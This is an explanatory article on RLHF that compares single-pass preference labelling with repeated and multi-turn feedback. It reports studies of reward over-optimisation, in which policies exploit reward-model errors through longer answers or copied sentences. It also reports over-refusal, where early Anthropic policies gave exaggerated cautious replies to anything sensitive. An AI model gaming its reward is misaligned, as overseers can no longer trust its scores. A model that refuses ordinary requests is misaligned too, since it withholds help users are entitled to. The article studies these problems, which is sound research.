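# Multi-turn, repeated feedback versus one-off labelling in aligning language models

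## What is the difference between labelling a reply once and giving feedback over many turns?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. A later stage, post-training, turns the model into one people can talk to, partly by using human judgement. People read two replies to the same request and say which is better, and training then makes replies of the preferred kind more likely.

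Developers can collect people's judgements of a model in different ways. At one extreme, annotators compare a fixed set of replies, submit their judgements and never see the model again. At the other, people talk with the model, react to what it writes, and judge it again after each update. The second arrangement is usually called interactive, online or multi-turn, but these terms cover several changes at once, and evidence for one change is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

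When a user asks for a weekend trip plan, the model can write one immediately, with a town, a hotel and two days of sights, or it can first ask about the user's budget and interests. Someone who sees only those two replies side by side may well pick the plan, because it looks like what the user asked for. After taking the trip, the user might wish the model had asked first.

### From a comparison to a trained model

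Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model using such comparisons. Lambert traces the canonical recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. The raw model first learns to imitate roughly 10,000 examples of requests with good answers, until it answers questions instead of extending them. The remaining steps use comparisons.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce the trip plan on one run and the question about budget on the next. The developer generates two such replies and shows them to an annotator, who picks one. The request, the preferred reply and the rejected reply together make up a preference label. Developers collect comparisons instead of full answers written by experts because, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a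 good one. But a label only ranks one reply above the other, so the preferred reply may still be wrong.

Annotators cannot read every reply that the model will produce in training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that scores replies in a person's place. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, which turns the request and the reply into a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, an old model of paired comparisons, connects those numbers with the labels. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of replies A and B. Then:

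P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 1 point more than B. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or about 73%, that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0, and a single score on its own doesn't measure how good a reply is.

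Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Each label has a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the annotator's choice. When the two replies' scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring reply and 1.31 if not. The larger loss produces the larger correction.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the policy, because the algorithm treats it as a rule for choosing replies. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 requests to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

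The reward model only approximates the annotators' judgement, and training reinforces whatever it scores highly, including its mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested for this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by splitting their labels in half and fitting a separate reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two sets of scores rose together at first, but diverged after about 150,000 training samples, when scores from the reward model used in training were higher. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. The check probably understates the problem, since two reward models fitted to labels from the same source can share the same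 errors.

The usual guard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is the request, y is the policy's reply, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The developer sets β, the strength of the penalty. For a single reply, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the reply's current probability to its starting probability. If training has made a reply ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers the reply's score by 0.23.

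*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kinds of reply on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The strength of the penalty is a tuning choice. Bai and colleagues set it at 0.001 and suspected they could have done without the penalty altogether.

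A turn is one message from the person together with the model's reply to it. In standard RLHF, as Lambert describes it, one request and one reply make up a complete episode. The next request comes from a dataset, and the reply can't affect it. A request may include a long earlier conversation, so the policy can read many turns, but the score covers only one reply. This is called single-turn training. In the trip example, the model asks about the budget and receives its score, and the episode ends before anyone answers.

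### DPO and GRPO

Two newer methods replace parts of this pipeline. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. They showed that the reward can be rewritten in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the policy can be trained directly on the labels. Training widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply, with each reply's probability measured relative to the starting model. The original DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, but Lambert describes later variants that draw new replies from the current policy during training.

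Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses reinforcement learning but needs fewer computing resources. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Bai and colleagues used. PPO normally needs an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate a reply's expected score. GRPO instead draws a group of replies to the same request, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). For example, scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3 become −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training makes the first two replies less likely and the last two more likely.

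Both are methods for changing the policy. Neither one settles where the feedback comes from or how much text a score has to cover.

### Three differences that vary separately

One difference is the number of rounds in which labels are collected. In single-pass annotation, people label a fixed set of replies once. Training then changes the model, and its new replies look less and less like the ones annotators judged, a mismatch called distribution shift. For example, if the original labels compared clumsy trip plans and the trained model writes polished ones, nobody has judged which of two polished plans is better. In repeated collection, annotators label the updated model's own outputs (on-policy data) and the model is retrained, over several rounds.

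Many rounds of training don't necessarily involve many rounds of collecting feedback. Lambert reports that leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training by 2026, but a developer can run several training stages on labels collected once. On-policy data doesn't require repeated collection either. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has one preference stage, with about a million on-policy pairs. The word "online" also has more than one meaning. Bai and colleagues used it for a procedure in which they retrained a new model at each round, and acknowledged that it conventionally refers to one model that keeps learning.

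Multi-turn training scores a reply by how the whole conversation turns out, rather than judging the reply alone. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), gives this a general form. It represents a conversation as a sequence q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂ and so on up to turn T, where each q is what the model has to respond to and each r is its response. The aim is to maximise the expected value of u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T, where u_t is the worth of turn t by whatever standard applies, such as user satisfaction or task success. Single-turn interaction is the case where T equals 1.

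A multi-turn conversation is more than a series of single exchanges because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. A clarifying question can bring out constraints the user had not mentioned, as when the trip planner asks about money. Li and colleagues therefore separate real interaction from tests on fixed transcripts. They place most tests in the family of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues, in the fixed group. In these tests, the user's second message is the same whatever the model writes in the first turn, so a question about budget would get no answer and the model could gain nothing by asking it.

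A judge can also compare two complete conversations and choose the one that went better, which gives a conversation-level preference. This preference takes into account the consequences of each reply, but if a six-turn conversation wins, it doesn't show which turns made it better. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment, which barely arises when the judge looks at a single reply.

A label is a mark someone makes to rate a reply, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two replies. A message is the next thing the user writes. A developer learns far more from "That's twice what I can spend, and I don't like museums" than from a click on the other plan, because the message gives the reasons. But it has no score, so a person or a model has to decide what it implies about the previous reply. Lambert describes written feedback as a richer signal that is more complicated to collect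 and that researchers have explored less than labels.

Users give implicit feedback when their ordinary follow-up messages show whether they were satisfied. A user who repeats a question probably did not get a good answer the first time, although they may have liked the answer and wanted another like it. Lambert lists this kind of feedback among the indirect measures developers may use, and warns against adopting such measures without asking how they interact with the setting they come from.

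### The same differences in real systems

Anthropic's 2022 project collected feedback over many turns but trained the model on single replies. Paid workers held live conversations with the model, chose between two replies at each turn, and continued from the one they had chosen. Bai and colleagues used these choices to fit a reward model that scores one reply at a time, and then had the policy write one reply to each stored request. They call a full conversation a "trajectory", but the steps they list describe training on one reply at a time. The project also varied the number of rounds without changing the workers' task, first using a fixed dataset and later using workers' labels on replies from models that the team updated roughly every week.

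People can judge whole sequences without having a conversation. In 2017 work that Lambert treats as the main reference for modern RLHF, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games by having people compare stretches of play, each many moves long, and label which they preferred.

Feedback from everyday use of a chat product can also be a label on a single reply rather than a message. Lambert reproduces a screen from an ordinary chat in which ChatGPT offered him two replies and asked him to choose one. Whether such choices are used for training depends on the product, since some developers use them only to compare models.

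A developer who wanted the trip planner to ask about budget more often could try changing any of the three, with different effects. New rounds of reply-level labels would give annotators new plans and questions to compare, but if they still prefer an immediate plan to a question, each round will reinforce the same behaviour. Annotators comparing complete conversations could favour the one with the budget question because it led to a better plan, though only if the plan improved enough to justify the user's extra effort. The user's own complaint about the price would show what the hasty plan had missed, but somebody would still have to work out that the planner should have asked about budget two messages earlier, rather than simply suggested a cheaper hotel.

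## How is the feedback collected?

Annotators can reward the trip planner's question about budget only if the task shows them such a question and gives them a reason to value it. Whether it does depends a good deal on who wrote the request and whether anything happens after the annotator chooses.

### Judging replies to other people's requests

In the simplest protocol, a labeller reads a request someone else wrote, compares some finished replies and moves on to the next request. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an early version at OpenAI in unusual detail. Labellers compared pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. They first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. They then compared the two and marked on a nine-point scale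 how confident they were that one was better. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports that the researchers agreed with their hired labellers on 46% of summarisation choices, when guessing would have given 25%. The labellers liked the trained model's summaries, but the researchers were disappointed with them. So for the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues paid labellers by the hour, trained them on examples that explained the researchers' own choices, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of pairs, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

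The researchers who designed the task agreed with each other on only 73% of the same kind of summary pair. Agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. After researchers had discussed a comparison, agreement reached about 95%. Perhaps one of them had often missed something, though discussion also makes people conform.

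Asking more people to label each pair helps. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected only one label per pair, because they preferred to label more pairs.

This project is the usual example of labelling on fixed replies, but it wasn't strictly single-pass. The team collected labels in large batches, retrained on all the labels gathered so far, and drew some later summaries from newer models. Labellers' standards could have shifted between batches, so most batches included some comparisons between the same two sources, a baseline model and the human-written summaries. The rate at which labellers preferred one over the other stayed roughly constant.

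*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, extended the protocol to general requests. Most of these requests came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page, and labellers wrote the rest. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each request. Ranking K replies yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. The pairs overlap, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one request at once.

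The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time.

InstructGPT's labellers had to work out what the customer wanted from the text of the request, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. The paper acknowledges that a labeller's reading could differ from what the customer meant. Someone labelling the two trip replies isn't taking the trip or paying for it, so they can't tell whether the hotel is too expensive. The team also stopped asking labellers whether a reply was potentially harmful, because answering required too much speculation about how somebody would use the reply. Only 8.4% of the customers' requests were chat, while nearly half were for the model to generate a piece of text.

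### Choosing a reply and continuing from it

In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers judged answers to their own requests and continued each conversation from the reply they chose. Bai and colleagues ran two versions of the task. In the helpfulness version, workers asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the better reply. In the red-teaming version, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the worse one.

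The instructions for the helpfulness task told workers to credit a reply that made a reasonable attempt to help at once, or that drew out information which would make it easier to help later. They also warned against padding, such as asking for a more detailed description of the pets when a user wants to know how to introduce a new dog to a cat, since the assistant doesn't need the description to begin. A worker following these rules could well prefer the budget question to the plan, but would have to choose before seeing whether asking it helped.

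Workers marked how strongly they preferred one reply over the other. Lambert describes the scale as having eight points, which leaves no middle option for a tie. Anthropic dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

The dataset has three parts, according to which models wrote the replies:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
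|---|---|---|
| The project's first model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models updated roughly weekly, over about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

In rejection sampling, the model drafts several replies, usually 16 here, and a reward model trained on the earlier labels picks which to show. The last row is the project's repeated collection, which contains no red-teaming. A conversation typically supplied about four comparisons, so the 162,000 comparisons come from roughly 40,000 conversations. Comparisons from the same conversation share a topic and a worker. When the team reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, so the labels reflect the tastes of a fairly small group.

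Anthropic's researchers agreed with these workers only about 63% of the time, well below OpenAI's figures. The team had chosen people who wrote well and held interesting conversations, guessing that they would also judge well, rather than selecting for agreement. It tried having workers review each other's conversations, but those who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores, and the models changed so often that the standard kept changing too.

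These figures are not enough to conclude that live conversation produces worse labels. The 63% comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were an unrepresentative sample, and OpenAI's 77% comes from one narrow task with heavily trained labellers. The researchers were also judging other people's conversations. A worker who wanted help with a real problem may have known things about it that weren't in the conversation, so the worker's label could be the better one.

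Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. People judging answers to their own questions may also favour replies that agree with them. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question of whether someone else should label the replies. A separate labeller would be harder to flatter, but is difficult to fit into a live conversation because the user has to know which reply to answer.

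### How each choice shapes the rest of the data

In this protocol, each choice records a preference and determines what the next turn will be about. Over four turns with two replies each, there are 16 possible sequences of choices, and the worker follows one. If the worker picks the trip plan at the first turn, the dataset will show that the worker preferred it to the budget question, but nobody will have answered that question. The conversations are therefore path-dependent, since later turns cover only situations that earlier choices led to.

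This caused a problem in the red-teaming data. Because workers continued from the more harmful reply, conversations got steadily worse, and nearly all the later turns followed bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues explain that the model learned from this data what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it learned little about how to reply well to a harmful request.

If the only aim is to avoid harm, a model can easily learn to refuse flatly, and few other responses will do better. Many of the project's earlier policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The team wanted a model closer to what it called a hostage negotiator, which would explain why a request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. To learn that, a model needs examples in which somebody pushes back against a good reply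 and the model has to respond again.

Training on a larger share of helpfulness requests partly solved the problem. For future datasets, Bai and colleagues recommended that workers mostly choose the reply that moves the conversation in the more beneficial direction, even while they are trying to provoke a harmful one. In early trials, workers were confused about picking the least harmful reply while trying to cause harm, and often made errors. Clearer instructions might fix that. The recommended method would also explore a model's weaknesses less fully than following the worst reply, which Anthropic had chosen for that reason. A developer could also keep workers' choices from steering the conversation by having them mark the better reply and then continue from one picked at random, although Bai and colleagues don't propose this and the conversations would be frustrating to hold.

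Labelling stored conversations avoids this dependence on the worker's choices but creates a different mismatch. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, NVIDIA took requests from collections of real chatbot conversations. In multi-turn conversations, it replaced the intermediate replies with newly generated ones and asked annotators to compare only candidates for the last reply. Annotators never saw the original intermediate replies that the user had been answering. If a user wrote "something cheaper, please" in response to an expensive trip plan, the request makes little sense after a new plan that is already cheap.

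### Rating each turn or the whole conversation

Annotators could instead judge the whole conversation once it ends. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared both approaches in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, using three pairs of chatbots from the same family. One pair differed in reply length, another in model size, and the third in whether the model had received extra training on dialogue.

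In one method, people chatted for six turns, chose between the two models' replies at each turn and continued from their choice, much as in Anthropic's interface. In another, people read two finished conversations, each between a person and one of the models, and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. A further group chatted with a single model, marked each reply as they went and gave the model a score out of 5 at the end. The table gives the win rate of the model that the team expected to be better, when the question was which one people preferred:

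| Difference between the models | Choice at each turn | Choice between conversations | Marks for each turn | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Larger model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Extra dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method did best throughout. Smith and colleagues suggest that turn-by-turn choices work well when one model's replies plainly don't fit the conversation, and that judging whole conversations works better for differences that build up gradually. They acknowledge that this is a guess, since they compared only three pairs of models. They also treated a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method, which assumes that the favoured model was better. A method that encouraged people to pick longer replies would look very sensitive in the first row.

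The 93% is the share of conversations in which the favoured model won more turns, leaving out the first turn. Counting every choice separately gives 80%, which is still well above 70%. But the people choosing at each turn were taking part in the conversation, while those comparing whole conversations were reading someone else's. Nonsensical replies may be more obvious to the person who has to answer them.

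The last two columns avoid this confusion because the same people gave both kinds of rating to the same conversations. The team asked which model people preferred, how human it seemed and how interesting it was, which makes nine comparisons across the three pairs of models. In all nine, the final scores separated the models more than the ratings of individual turns did. But the final scores also varied more when the team repeated its measurements. Each conversation yields only one final score, compared with six ratings of individual turns.

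Final scores also tend to depend more on later turns, according to a regression Smith and colleagues fitted to predict the final score from the marks for each turn. A trip planner that asked a useful question at the start but made a clumsy joke at the end might get a lower final score than it deserved.

Calculating a dialogue's score from the scores of its single turns doesn't reliably give a judgement of the whole either. *Soda-Eval* (2024) argues that the lowest turn score represents a dialogue better than the average does, because one critical error can ruin an otherwise good conversation. But when the study used the lowest score, most of the dialogues got the same result.

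People judging a single reply may also be unable to tell where it will lead. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) tested this with conversations about emotional support and charitable giving. A computer search ranked pairs of replies partly by how the dialogue turned out afterwards, and two annotators judged 160 pairs for each task without seeing what followed. Agreement was moderate to substantial. Where the annotators differed from the computed ranking, they had often called the pair a tie. The ranking could have been wrong, or perhaps they couldn't foresee how the conversation would develop, as with an annotator looking at the budget question.

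Annotators don't seem to find it especially hard to agree on the quality of whole conversations. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five annotators rated the overall quality of dialogues between students and chatbots. All five agreed on 45% of the dialogues, four agreed on 25%, and three on the remaining 30%. Two annotators picked at random would therefore have agreed roughly 70% of the time. This is close to OpenAI's figures for single replies, although ratings and choices between two replies aren't strictly comparable.

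A developer can also collect labels for both individual turns and whole conversations. *InterMT* (2025), a public dataset of conversations that mix text and images, includes both, with 32,459 human annotations in total.

### What it costs

Collecting feedback during a conversation takes time. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used the choose-and-continue protocol with 283 people, mainly to test assistants trained with simulated users. Participants worked on a piece of writing over at least five turns. They took a median of 78 seconds to write a message and 128 seconds to choose between the replies, including the time to type a reason of at least 12 words. Choosing without giving a reason would be quicker.

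In total, each comparison took nearly three and a half minutes. At that pace, the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the first part of Anthropic's dataset would take about 2,500 hours. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10, or about $2 per comparison. InstructGPT labellers usually didn't have to write a message, and each ranking they made produced at least six comparisons, though these overlapped.

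Conversation-level preferences take even more time to collect if people hold the conversations. Two five-turn conversations require ten messages, or 13 minutes of writing at the pace Suh and colleagues measured, and yield one label. The same ten messages would yield ten labels if the worker chose a reply at each turn. Reading existing conversations is much faster. In the study by Smith and colleagues, choosing between two conversations took a little over a minute on average, compared with about a minute and a half for each choice made while chatting. The first figure looks too small to include the time spent holding the conversations. The same team also tried conversations in which each model wrote both sides, which required no human writing, and got broadly similar win rates.

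Payments to annotators are only part of what a commercial developer spends. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000 and runs for around six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still settling the instructions, and hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. They may have to book specialists in areas such as mathematics weeks ahead, so they can't always postpone collection until their next model is ready. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference labels for Llama 2.

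### What developers disclose

Few developers publish the data they pay for. Writing in November 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Leading companies treat such data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders don't know what share of the labels behind the latest models comes from people rather than from other models. In Lambert's account, annotators normally label only the last reply in a conversation. When they label every turn, the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply, as it did at Anthropic in 2022.

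NVIDIA's datasets are the main recent exception. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people labelled each sample independently, and the published label averages the three scores that agreed most closely. This protects the data from a careless annotator but can discard a reasonable minority view.

Researchers without a budget for annotation rely on older data or on labels from models. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one openly available mixture of about 800,000 comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the largest part, which has 340,025 rows. The largest source of human judgements is Anthropic's set of helpfulness comparisons from 2022, with 115,396 rows. GPT-4 also labelled the two sets that the paper describes as multi-turn, which total about 22,000 rows. Training a current model on the Anthropic set means using people's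 judgements of replies from much weaker models.

Annotators often have to explain their preferences. In the public NVIDIA data, these explanations are one or two sentences long. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that many datasets keep such explanations, but the usual training method for judge models ignores them. An annotator who rejected the trip plan because the model never asked about money may have written that down, but a reward model trained only on the choice has to infer the reason from many other comparisons.

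## Does collecting labels in repeated rounds beat collecting them once?

Collecting labels in repeated rounds beats collecting them once in most experiments that compare the two. The gain ranges from none on some simple writing tasks to needing only a tenth as many labels, and the largest gains come from experiments that used a model in place of human annotators.

### Why labels go out of date

A reward model learns only from the replies that annotators compared. Suppose the first trip plans were short and careless, and annotators tended to pick the longer of two because it left less out. The reward model may learn to score longer plans higher. Training then makes the plans longer than any the annotators saw, and the scores keep rising after the extra length has stopped helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give answer length as an example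 of this problem and mention having seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

Anthropic's reward models made a similar mistake on an unfamiliar kind of reply. In one test, they compared two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation with wrong figures. The models strongly preferred the explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because researchers had written the explanation by hand, and the models had trained only on replies from language models.

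Gao and colleagues measured how over-optimisation develops. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model, which they call the gold model, took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The team trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold model to check how good the replies really were. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score used in training kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score:

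R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the policy. α sets how fast quality rises, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, for example, quality peaks when d is about 10 and returns to its starting level when d is about 28.

More labels led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Four passes through the same labels gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass through four times as many labels did much better. The KL penalty, the usual guard against over-optimization, had an effect similar to stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

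DPO has no separate reward model, but it also over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### What a fixed set of labels can support

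Theorists call the requirement on a fixed dataset coverage. The dataset must contain the kinds of reply that a good policy would write, often enough to learn from. A common way to measure this is:

C = max π\*(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here μ is the model that wrote the labelled replies, π\* is the policy the developer wants, and the maximum runs over all requests x and replies y. A small C means good coverage. Suppose the ideal trip planner asks about the budget 60% of the time, and μ did so once in a thousand replies. Then C is at least 600, and 10,000 labelled replies would include only about ten such questions. If μ never asked, C is infinite, and labelling more of its replies can't directly show whether asking is a good idea.

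Real reward models generalise, so they can do better than this suggests. A model trained on labels that favour useful questions about medicine or computer trouble may also score questions about travel budgets sensibly. But the developer can't be sure of that without labelling some travel-budget questions.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a fixed set of comparisons can support, however cleverly a developer uses it. Their proof rests on a simple observation. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. In their simplified model, the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve, so the labels reveal nothing about any other reply. At best, a policy can find the best of the replies that were compared, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws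 grows. The possible gain is roughly proportional to:

√min(log M, K)

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of labels. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. Letting K grow much beyond log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

The team checked the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. Smaller reward models learned from up to 300,000 of its labels and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each new request. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the quality achieved. A version without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. A straight line explained only 57%.

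All the labelled replies came from one unchanging model, and Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about how good the replies are. A developer who uses early labels to decide what to label next breaks that assumption, so the same ceiling may not apply to repeated collection. They leave that case to future work.

### From Atari games to batches of summaries

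Christiano and colleagues tested single-pass collection on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variation they gathered them all at the beginning. Both versions used about 5,500 labels for each game and 700 for each robot task, which a computer generated from the true score.

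The variation with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Perhaps the early clips showed many missed balls and few winning shots. Early labels may stay useful for longer with a language model, because it already writes competent text before training on labels begins, whereas a program that learns a game from scratch changes enormously during training.

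OpenAI's 2019 experiments with a language model gave mixed results. In the online version, OpenAI kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. In the offline version, it collected labels only on the original model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports almost no difference between the two for continuing a story in a given style. When each model was trained with 5,000 labels, people split evenly between the two models' cheerful continuations and preferred the online model's vivid ones by 52% to 48%.

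For summaries, by contrast, the online model beat the offline model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles when each was trained on 60,000 labels, according to the table of results. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. These figures are noisy. In the same table, an online model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 on 60% of Reddit posts, probably because of chance differences between training runs. Repeating the runs with human labels would have been expensive.

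The winning summariser also learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles, perhaps because labellers could check a copied sentence quickly. The team said it failed to catch this because it collected labels online, so a poor labeller's choices might reach the reward model before anyone noticed them. Collecting new labels keeps a reward model up to date with the policy, but it also keeps training the model on any shortcuts the labellers take.

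The continuous system was also hard to build and debug, because a fault in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training stopped everything. The team recommended working in batches instead, where a developer labels one batch, trains the reward model, trains the policy with the reward model frozen, and then labels the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way in 2020, although they called it offline. They also used larger models and supervised their labellers more closely, so we can't tell how much the batches contributed to their better summaries.

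### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic ran a better-controlled comparison in 2022, again with human labels. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of labelled replies of that quality. To address this, each week they trained the best policy they could, had workers compare its replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

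Workers clearly preferred the resulting models to earlier ones trained without the weekly data. But the newer models had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could read twice as much text at once. The team therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, both trained only for helpfulness:

| | Base run | Mixed run |
|---|---|---|
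| Replies by the project's first model | about 44,000 comparisons | about 15,000 |
| Replies picked by rejection sampling | none | about 15,000 |
| Replies by the weekly updated models | none | about 15,000 |

Each dataset had its own reward model, and all training settings were the same. Workers compared snapshots of the two policies from various points in training and clearly preferred the policy from the mixed run.

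So neither the amount of data nor the settings can explain the improvement. But the experiment doesn't show that weekly repetition was necessary. Two-thirds of the comparisons in the mixture were between replies from stronger systems than those in the base data, and half of these comparisons came from rejection sampling, which needed only one earlier round of labels. A developer who waited for a strong model and then labelled its replies once might have got much of the same benefit. A third run on 44,000 rejection-sampled comparisons would help to test this.

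The workforce also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues expect that the workers improved, so the later labels may have been more careful as well as more recent. They also discouraged repetition, so experienced workers may have moved towards more esoteric conversations. They trained only one pair of policies, so the result could partly be due to chance.

The final reward model, trained on all the data, correctly predicted 74% of workers' choices between replies by the first model, 70% for rejection-sampled replies and 67% for replies by the weekly models. Guessing would give 50%. The team concluded that better replies are harder to tell apart. This fits OpenAI's finding that its own researchers agreed less often when both summaries came from the same trained policy. If people are less consistent about such pairs, no reward model can predict their choices very well. The reward model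 also had the fewest training examples from the weekly models.

Bai and colleagues took these figures as reason for optimism about further rounds. The harder comparisons may well be more informative, but their labels are also likely to be noisier.

They also worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies more alike. If the current trip planner nearly always writes a plan, workers will keep comparing plans with each other and never see the budget question. The team partly dealt with this by showing workers several models at once, taken from different weeks and stages of training.

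The weekly rounds didn't end over-optimisation either. Workers' preference for later snapshots grew much less than the reward model predicted, partly because the stored conversations used in training differed from live ones.

### How much further rounds add

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of several rounds. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each. The gold score then becomes:

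d(α − β log d + β log k)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the score. With α at 1, β at 0.3 and d at 10, a single round gives a score of about 3.1. Two rounds add 2.1 to that score, four add 4.2, and eight add 6.2. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. Extra rounds also wouldn't remove the loss caused by random error in the reward model. Some replies get high scores through that error, and picking the highest scores always favours them. In the formula this loss is part of α, which k doesn't affect.

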